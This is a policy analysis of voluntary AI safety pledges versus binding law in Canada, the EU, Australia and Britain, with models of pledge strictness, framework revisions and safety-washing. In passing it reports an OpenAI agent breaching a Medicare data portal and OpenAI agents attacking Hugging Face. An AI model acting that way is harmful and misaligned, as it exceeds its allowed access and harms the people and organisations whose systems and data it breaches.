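President Trump and the Republican leaders in Congress never promised a law on frontier AI, so the 2026 accord had little to displace. Canada, the European Union, Australia and Britain are better places to look for crowding out, because authorities in all four had promised or drafted binding rules while a voluntary alternative was available.

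### Canada's stopgap

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 to reform privacy law and create a new statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Act would have imposed duties on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems and left most of the detail to later regulations. ChatGPT came out five months later. In September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which listed measures for companies to take "in advance of binding regulation" under the Act. The first signatories included Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus, but none of the big American developers.

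The bill's prospects were fairly good at that point. The House of Commons had approved it in principle in April, and the governing Liberals, who lacked a majority, had a support agreement with the New Democrats. Two months after launching the code, Champagne sent the committee studying the bill a set of amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which the code also covered. This strongly suggests that he did not want the code to replace the law.

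The committee began voting on individual clauses in April 2024 but did not get past the privacy half of the bill. From late September, a dispute over unrelated government documents blocked most business in the Commons. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the suspension of Parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills, including this one.

The code had nothing to do with any of that. It may have contributed to the earlier delay, because ministers with a stopgap in place had less reason to separate the AI half of the bill from the privacy half and try to pass it alone. But this is a guess, and the government had just strengthened the bill, which suggests it hadn't lost interest.

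After the election of April 2025, Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would not simply bring the Act back. He wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and he pointed out that the United States and China did not want constraints. He turned to a new national AI strategy. The code remained in place and, like the White House commitments of 2023, had no end date. If it had expired in January 2025, Solomon would have had to renew it or explain what would replace it.

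### Codes of conduct instead of duties in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the companies that make them. That November, while Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text, France, Germany and Italy opposed such duties. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no penalties at first, though the EU could add some later if companies kept breaking the codes.

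The three governments argued that the risk comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses. The same model might write birthday cards and screen job applicants, and only the second use needs much supervision. They also objected to imposing untested rules on a young technology. And they had companies to protect. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were much smaller than their American rivals, so compliance costs would have burdened them more. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral.

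Their opponents replied that only the developer can fix some faults. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't retrain the model or find out how its maker tested it. If the developer had no legal duties, responsibility would fall on the small company, so an association of small European technology firms opposed the codes. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules for the most powerful models.

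Voting rules helped Parliament because France, Germany and Italy could not block the law on their own. They have about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block a law among the member states, but a blocking minority must also include at least four countries. The Act also needed Parliament's consent, and both sides wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024. They reached one on 8 December 2023. It gave all makers of general-purpose models duties on documentation and copyright. Heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Very few models exceeded that threshold at the time. Companies can still use codes to show that they comply with the Act.

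This was an open attempt to replace a legal duty with voluntary codes, and it mostly failed. Some duty on foundation models had been likely before its opponents proposed codes instead, and binding duties passed a few weeks later. These were narrower than the ones Parliament had voted for, so the offer of codes may have helped to weaken them. But no company had signed a code by then, and the wish to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha explains the narrowing at least as well.

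### Australia's two sets of guardrails

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing systems before use and keeping records. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, published the same day, proposed making nine of the ten compulsory. It replaced the tenth, which was to consult the people affected by a company's systems, with a requirement to demonstrate compliance through a formal assessment. The mandatory version would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

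Companies were meant to prepare for the law by following the voluntary standard. The standard was guidance from a government agency, and companies didn't have to sign or promise anything. Australia is therefore a test of whether official voluntary guidance can displace a law, which is slightly different from whether a pledge can.

The law was a serious proposal, but the government had not drafted a bill or chosen between a single AI statute and changes to existing laws. Ed Husic, the minister responsible, lost his place in the government after the election of May 2025, although his party won it easily. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left any gaps. The government dropped the idea of separate guardrails legislation in its National AI Plan of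 December 2025, which relied on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute.

The main reasons for the retreat were the desire for economic growth and the belief that existing law could handle most problems. The voluntary guidance was part of the package that replaced the proposal, so it may have made the retreat easier to defend. However, the Productivity Commission's argument about regulatory costs would have been much the same without a voluntary standard.

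In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November ministers were preparing tougher rules, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The voluntary guidance evidently did little to reduce demand for a law after the breach. But supporters of the 2024 proposal could fairly complain that Australia had lost about two years and was starting again.

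### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party made the clearest promise of the four. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a majority of more than 170 seats, so it could have passed almost any bill. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer words, but the accompanying list of bills had none on AI.

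At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain's testing body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the voluntary agreements were working and that a bill within the next year would make them legally binding. At that stage the pledge helped the case for a law because it gave ministers something specific to put into a bill.

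The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that a larger bill could also cover copyright. Neither report attributed the delay to the companies' promises.

By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and the pressure to legislate was much greater. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban developing or operating artificial superintelligence. This goes far beyond what the manifesto had promised. The government said the bill was not the right approach. But a spokesperson also said that ministers should not assume existing rules "will always be sufficient"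 (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's reasoning also leaves out most of the danger, since a model trained in California can cause harm in Britain.

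Narayan was less relaxed a few days later. He said in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government could not leave it to AI developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their own products. Most of the remedies he announced were within the government's own control, such as better cyber defences and plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He also said he was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords.

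A week later the government proposed an amendment to that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The power could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre uses its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more modestly, as a way to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow only after consultation with industry.

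Smith opposes the amendment and has reason to emphasise its reach, but even the modest version would give ministers some legal power over AI risks. So the voluntary arrangement had not stopped all binding regulation. The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

That announcement came as Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs, where he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed four guardrails, including that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. These would make a reasonable outline for a British statute, but Burnham wanted other countries to agree to them during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. In the meantime, he asked the companies to be transparent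 and offered them AISI's help with testing.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House on 17 September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then developed a set of principles in confidential talks with the participants and published it on 4 December. As summarised in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the principles ask developers to build AI for the good of humanity and nature, and to be careful with the most advanced systems. They also want those who control AI to answer for how they use it. Others concern fulfilling work, education and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens.

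The press has reported signatories, but it is unclear who signed, because the Ditchley Foundation names only contributors, including some from Amazon. LaCasse adds that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, welcomed the principles and said that AI developers had a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", but an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken such a promise.

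The principles can't have caused the delays of 2025, because they didn't exist yet. They include no tests, deadlines or right of inspection, so they are also a poor substitute for the promised law. If the Swiss experiments on voluntary business initiatives are a guide, promises this vague should do little to reduce public demand for regulation.

Two days after the principles were published, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a frontier AI law in a BBC interview. His stated reasons concerned access to models and the limits of what one country can do. Ministers did not use the principles as an excuse for not legislating. The King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles, ABC News reports, but didn't say whether that should involve legislation. British monarchs avoid taking sides on such questions in public.

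The royal gathering in September may have mattered more than the text. In his October statement, Narayan described it as one of several occasions when the government worked with the companies and US officials "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So for ministers, the gathering was partly a chance to preserve this voluntary access, which was much more useful than the text.

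### The fear of losing access

*Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the business secretary as saying that the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, and that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

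Two kinds of access to AI models are at stake, and only one depends on a pledge. British businesses and public bodies want to buy the best models, but a developer could refuse to sell in Britain whether or not it had made a pledge, so the fear of losing these products is about investment and trade. AISI's early access, by contrast, exists only by voluntary agreement. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

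If that fear influenced ministers, the voluntary arrangement did crowd out regulation, by a route that the economic models don't cover. Suppose ministers think a testing law would be worth 10 if the companies complied, but see a 40% chance that the companies would withdraw from Britain's testing, making the law worth nothing. The law is then worth 6 on average. A government with no testing arrangement would pass it, but one that already has voluntary access worth 7 would not, because it would be giving up 7 for 6. Ministers could decide this without being complacent or misled, and they have more to lose when the voluntary testing works better.

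This also gives companies a reason to let ministers believe they might leave. Whether they would is uncertain. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding law on frontier models and Britain doesn't. Even if that law explains the whole difference, it affected only about one release in 25, and some of those were only delayed. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so companies may be less willing to accept rules there.

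In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) challenged the value of the voluntary cooperation ministers were protecting. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that such cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If a company can end the arrangement at any time, the 7 in the example is too high. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or halt its release, and recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

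Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. Byrne maintains that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. It has the legal power to do so, but most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so a British regulator would have little leverage over a company willing to stop selling in Britain.

### Comparing the four

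| | Chance of a law beforehand | Main reasons for the outcome | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Fairly good | A stalled committee, then the suspension of Parliament | The bill died in January 2025, and the government did not simply reintroduce it |
| European Union | Very good | Parliament insisted on binding duties, and both sides wanted a deal before elections | Binding duties, narrower than Parliament's version |
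| Australia | Moderate, with no bill drafted | Economic growth and confidence in existing laws | Proposal dropped in 2025, tougher rules in preparation after the Medicare breach |
| Britain | Good | Alignment with the US, copyright, fear of losing access | No frontier AI bill, though some related powers in a cyber security bill |

Canada, Australia and Britain all retreated from regulation in 2025, although their voluntary instruments dated from different times. The Bletchley arrangement was more than a year old when Britain first delayed its bill to protect relations with Washington, and Canada's code was nearly two years old when Solomon changed course. Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025, and in February his vice-president, JD Vance, warned governments at the Paris AI summit against excessive regulation. In November, the European Commission also proposed postponing the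 AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. American pressure and fear of falling behind explain this pattern much better than the pledges do.

Lobbying is harder to separate out, because companies can lobby for delay and offer voluntary cooperation in the same meeting. In the EU, Mistral's influence on the French position is fairly well documented. In Britain, influence is harder to document because an official can worry about a company withdrawing from AISI even if the company never mentions it.

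Britain is the closest of the four to a case of voluntary pledges crowding out regulation. A law was likely, only the government was blocking it, and officials reportedly worried that legislating would lose them a voluntary arrangement. But that worry is first recorded in late 2026, after nearly two years of delay for other reasons, so it probably did more to prolong the delay than to start it. Burnham's hopes for an international agreement may also be delaying a law, since ministers can present one as premature while the G20 negotiates.

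The EU case is the clearest evidence against crowding out. Three large governments proposed codes as a replacement for legal duties, and the duties passed anyway. The EU differed from Britain in two ways. The European Parliament had its own power to refuse a deal and was willing to use it, and the codes were still only a proposal. In November 2023 the EU had no testing arrangement with the companies, so it could legislate without putting one at risk.

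## Whether a joint pledge fixes a weak standard

When a government settles for a pledge, how much the public loses depends on how strict the pledge is. Critics who call joint pledges weak usually mean both that companies initially agree on a low standard and that the standard stays low. These claims need separate evidence, because a pledge could start weak and get stricter every year, or start strict and slowly weaken.

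### The least willing company sets the level

Suppose six AI companies are negotiating a pledge, and the strictest text each would sign, on a scale of 0 to 10, is 2, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 8. If all six have to sign, the text can't be stricter than 2, because the least willing company would reject anything above that. This lowest-common-denominator outcome is a simple version of Manzini's result about voluntary agreements.

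| Who signs | Strictest text they will all accept | Strictness added up over the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 | 12 |
| All but the least willing | 3 | 15 |
| All but the two least willing | 5 | 20 |
| The two most willing | 7 | 14 |

Leaving out the two least willing companies raises the pledge's standard from 2 to 5. Whether that makes the public safer depends on the kind of risk. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each company's precautions reduce its own share of the risk, and four companies at 5 are probably better than six at 2. If the danger is that a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, he will pick the model with the weakest safeguards, so four careful companies don't help much if two others have promised nothing.

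Larger groups make the problem worse. If six companies' limits were scattered at random between 0 and 10, the strictest text they could all sign would average about 1.4. For sixteen companies, the number that first signed the Seoul commitments, it would average about 0.6.

Malhotra's experiments suggested that a voluntary programme reduces demand for a law mainly when the whole industry joins. If so, the pledge most likely to prevent a law also tends to be the weakest, because its terms have to be acceptable to the most reluctant firm. A company that wants to prevent a law then has two reasons to bring that firm in, since the pledge becomes easier to keep and looks more complete. The failed replication is a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding, at least for the general public.

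The limits also change with the threat of legislation. The same six companies might agree on 4 in a year when a bill was advancing and on 1 when it wasn't, so a weak text doesn't always mean that one company was stubborn.

### Ways around the lowest common denominator

The willing companies could pay the reluctant ones. Suppose that moving the text from 2 to 5 would cost the two least willing companies a total of 60 and would be worth 25 to each of the other four, who worry that a rival's accident could damage the whole industry. The four would gain 100, so they could pay the other two 60 and still be better off. Cash payments between competitors would raise antitrust concerns, so payment in kind is more likely. A company that publishes a good safety technique lowers the cost of strictness for everyone else, which has much the same effect as paying them. Governments can also compensate reluctant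 companies with contracts or favourable treatment.

Companies can agree more easily to a strict pledge if its wording is vague. The Seoul commitments contained a strict clause, under which a company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below certain thresholds. Sixteen companies could accept this because each would set its own thresholds. In the example, it is as if all six signed a text that read like a 7 and then did what they had already planned. That is arguably worse than openly signing a 2, because legislators can at least see that a 2 is weak.

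A pledge is also only a minimum, and members can exceed it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition often pushes them to. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He calls this a race to the top. He runs the company that comes out of the story best, and he doesn't count cases. But there is one well-known example. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, as Anthropic (2026) points out. (The British government was also asking companies for safety policies that autumn, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.)

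A company can also be willing to accept a stricter rule than the one it follows now, provided everyone else has to follow it too. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic would accept a wait at least four times as long if its rivals had to wait too. A joint pledge could therefore, in principle, be stricter than anything its members do alone. But unlike a law, it would still need the least willing company to sign.

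### How a standard gets stuck

A weak standard that was easy to write may become hard to change, and one reason is the money companies have already spent on meeting it. Suppose a weak testing system costs a company 10 to set up and a strict one would have cost 12. Choosing the strict system at the start would have cost only 2 more. Once the company has the weak system, keeping it costs nothing further, while building the strict one costs another 7 if half of the old work carries over. The extra cost of strictness has risen from 2 to 7, although the risk is the same.

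A promise that most companies keep also becomes the benchmark for reasonable conduct, both in negligence cases and among insurers, investors and journalists, who compare companies with each other. A company that meets the common standard avoids most criticism, and anyone who wants to double that standard has to explain why the whole industry is wrong.

The companies that wrote a standard tend to defend it. They have staff whose jobs depend on it, and they may like that newcomers find it expensive to meet. This gives them a reason to resist loosening the standard as well as tightening it, so lock-in can protect a good standard as easily as a bad one.

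Finally, legislators short of time copy existing standards into law, and changing them then takes another vote. OpenAI already keeps two documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework has covered legal requirements in California and the EU since May 2026, while its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework is more likely to stay unchanged, since OpenAI has little reason to revise it until the law changes.

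Joint pledges are also harder to strengthen, because the company whose limit set the level can veto an increase. If the six companies' limits rose to 2, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 9, five companies would accept a text of 5, but the pledge would stay at 2 because the sixth would veto the change.

### What companies changed in their safety frameworks

There have been too few joint pledges to test properly whether they lock in a weak standard. Individual companies' safety frameworks provide better evidence, and they are easier to revise because no rival can veto a change. If even these frameworks had gone unrevised, joint pledges would very probably go unrevised too.

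AI developers have kept changing their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in less than three years. Some of the main changes the three best-known developers made in 2025 and 2026 strengthened their policies, and others weakened them.

| Date | Company | Removed or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance | |
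| March 2025 | Anthropic | Promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | New thresholds, including one for help to state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Compulsory tests for spreading disinformation; requirements may change if a rival releases a risky model | Published reports on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
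| September 2025 | Google | | Threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Commitment to pause if safeguards are inadequate | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, external review in some cases |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | | A trust that helps govern the company can demand external review |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Duty to disclose when it redacts a public report |
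| August 2026 | OpenAI | | Stronger monitoring and security |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | | The 14-day wait |

OpenAI stopped requiring disinformation tests (Fortune, 2025), and five months later Google added its threshold for manipulation. If companies were converging on a common standard and getting stuck there, they would probably not be moving in opposite directions on the same risk.

Google said it changed its principles because of global competition for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win. Companies' reasons for loosening other commitments differ a good deal.

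### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, as the company summarized the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite that replaced it the most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

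Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous, so a model could pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge and still no one could show that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone, since the strictest security level would probably require help from national security agencies. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

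The underlying argument is that if one company stops to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This collective action argument is reasonable, but it is also very convenient for any company that would rather not stop.

Anthropic kept two firm commitments to delay its work, and both depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one is careless. Yet Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few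 months apart". Because one careless competitor is enough to void the second commitment, the least careful company still sets the standard, even though Anthropic wrote the policy alone.

OpenAI adopted a looser version of the same idea in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions do limit OpenAI, particularly the public announcement. But on the scale of 0 to 10, a company at 7 could drop to 3 after a rival released a model at 2 and still be the more careful of the two. If every developer had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all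 of them to loosen their requirements.

OpenAI's best-documented changes since then have strengthened its safeguards instead. In August 2026, the company announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model in its framework's "Critical" category for cybersecurity for the first time, which meant stronger safeguards.

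A framework can also weaken without a change in wording if fewer people are applying it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Lock-in, erosion or learning

Under lock-in, a standard would stay the same while models became more dangerous, and companies would turn down improvements because they already did what everyone else did. Under erosion, companies would loosen requirements because of their rivals, just as these requirements began to constrain them. If companies were learning, they would tighten some requirements and loosen others based on what works, whether or not a requirement was about to constrain them.

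Some of the changes on record look like companies learning from experience. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its full round of tests from every three months to every six, because frequent testing left its teams no time to improve the tests. It had also just finished a round three days late (Anthropic, 2026), but such a short delay is unlikely to have been the reason for the change.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its third safety level, ASL-3, in the same month it first put that level into effect. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threat at this level was outsiders misusing one. That may well be right, but the timing would also fit a gradual weakening of the standard.

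Of everything in the record, the February 2026 rewrite looks the most like erosion. The company did learn that its tests were ambiguous, but competition and politics are not evidence that a pause had become less useful. Anthropic also dropped its obligation to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards less than nine months before that obligation might have mattered. On 10 November, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it stated in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. The old policy had a similar threshold, though defined differently, that would have triggered the obligation.

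Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. Defenders of the rewrite say that people should judge each change on its merits, and that companies will promise very little if they can never correct a mistake. They have a point, and Anthropic could instead have kept the old wording and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it always complied. But if Anthropic meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so in 2023.

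Anthropic then slowed down anyway, and by the end of November it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). No incident had forced the delay, which came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares rose about 8% in early trading.

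In February, Anthropic gave up the obligation to pause but kept the option. The difference matters to a legislator deciding whether a pledge can substitute for a law, because a six-week delay in 2026 is little evidence of what the company will do in 2028 if a rival is a month ahead and shareholders are asking questions.

In exchange, outsiders got more information. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of its August 2026 risk report. METR then said publicly that the published version understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The policy before February did not guarantee the public such a check. Anthropic also set itself public goals and met at least one early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists an automated search for ways around the company's safeguards as complete almost three months ahead of schedule.

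This record mostly supports ITIF's view that companies can revise soft law quickly. It gives less support to the hope that they will make it stricter. OpenAI's tightening followed an attack by its own agents, which fits the more careful claim that pledges seldom get stricter without outside pressure. Anthropic's changes of April 2026 are evidence against that claim, but they concern who reviews the company's reports and put little burden on the company.

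Erosion may be worse for the public than lock-in. In the earlier example of a bill whose chances fell from 40% to 30%, the public gained from a pledge worth 2 and lost from one worth 1. If the companies weaken the pledge from 2 to 1 after legislators have turned to other issues, the public loses, whereas it would have gained from a pledge locked in at 2.

Through all these revisions, each company has kept writing its own standard and can still change it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and finds that voluntary commitments by frontier developers have the weakest institutional design. These commitments are also what governs the most capable systems in practice. If any arrangement has become entrenched since 2023, it is probably this one, though Congress's inaction explains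 that at least as well as the pledges do.

### Whether three years is long enough

Eight revisions by one company are enough to reject the claim that voluntary standards become fixed quickly, but slower kinds of lock-in could still develop. Negligence cases take years to reach judgment, so courts have had little chance to treat common practice as the measure of reasonable care. Statutes that copy company practice are recent, so legislators have had little time to revise them or refuse to.

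The record of joint pledges is too short to show much either way. If signatories normally had a 30% chance of revising a pledge in any given year, about a third of pledges would survive three years unchanged by chance. Only about 6% would survive eight years, so an unchanged text would then begin to suggest that revisions are rarer than assumed. The wait may be shorter in AI, because a test designed for the chatbots of 2023 can be nearly useless for the agents of 2026, and an unchanged standard looks out of date sooner.

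The signatories of the September 2026 accord agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which may give clearer evidence of whether lock-in occurs. It would be lock-in if most of them came to favour a stricter common test that they could afford, but the text didn't change because one company refused or because all of them had built their audits around the old test. Outsiders would need to know what the companies had proposed to each other, though, and the accord doesn't oblige anyone to publish that.

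## Pledges as cover: what safety-washing is and how to detect it

A weak pledge does more harm if legislators mistake it for a strong one. Critics accuse AI companies of encouraging this mistake through safety-washing, which means publicising promises or partial measures to appear safer than they are. The word is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares greenwashing with companies' exaggeration of how much AI they use, and notes that both exploit claims outsiders can't easily verify. Claims about the safety of an unreleased AI model are harder to verify than most.

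Research on greenwashing describes two main methods, though many disappointing pledges involve neither. In selective disclosure, a company publishes its good results and withholds the bad ones, so the overall impression is false even though every statement is true. In symbolic action, a company sets up a policy, committee or label that has little connection with what its staff do.

| Promise | What the company does | What it tells the public | Safety-washing? |
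|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model before release | Misses one test by mistake | Reports the missed test | No, an honest failure |
| Invest in safety | Spends a small amount | States the amount | No, a vague promise that it kept |
| Test every model before release | Tests them all, with some bad results | Publishes only the good results | Yes, by selective disclosure |
| Have a safety board review each release | Ignores the board's advice | Advertises the board as a safeguard | Yes, by symbolic action |

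Some AI researchers use "safety-washing" in another sense. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly rise with a model's general capability. A developer can then report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. The fault is in the benchmark and can mislead even a company that keeps all its promises.

### How a misleading pledge could stop a law

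Legislators can't see how carefully a company tests its models, so critics worry that they treat a signed pledge as evidence of care and so underestimate the need for a law.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading companies are careless. A law would be worth 20 to the public if they are careless and nothing otherwise, and passing it would take time and effort worth 8. The law's expected benefit is 10, so she supports it. Then the companies sign a pledge, and she lowers her estimate to 30%. The expected benefit falls to 6, and she drops the law. But if careless companies were just as likely to sign as careful ones, the pledge gave her no reason to change her estimate.

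The argument is sound within its limits, but the White House pledges provide no clear example of a legislator making this mistake. Speaker Johnson had ruled out leading on AI safety before the 2026 accord, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing after the 2023 pledge.

### When a signature is informative

Economists would ask whether signing is a costly signal, meaning an action that costs more for companies that want to fake it. Suppose signing a pledge brings any company goodwill worth 10. A careful company already does most of what the pledge requires, so keeping it costs only 4. A careless company would have to spend 30, so it would rather sign and break the pledge. If nobody checks, both sign, and nobody can tell them apart by their signatures.

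Now suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of exposing the careless company, which would then lose 20. Its expected loss is 12, more than the goodwill is worth, so it doesn't sign. The careful company still gains 6 by signing. A signature now identifies a careful company, even though signing is free.

The cost has to fall on companies that break the pledge, because making the pledge expensive to sign would not have the same effect. If signing cost 7 and nobody checked, the careful company would lose 1 overall and so would not sign, while the careless one would still gain 3.

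The 2023 commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them, so signing was weak evidence that a company was careful about safety. Under the 2026 accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so the main risks to a careless company would be a leak or a resignation.

### What the 2023 signatories did

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find faults. Two of them separately answered every question for each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

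The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack own models to find faults (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
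| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

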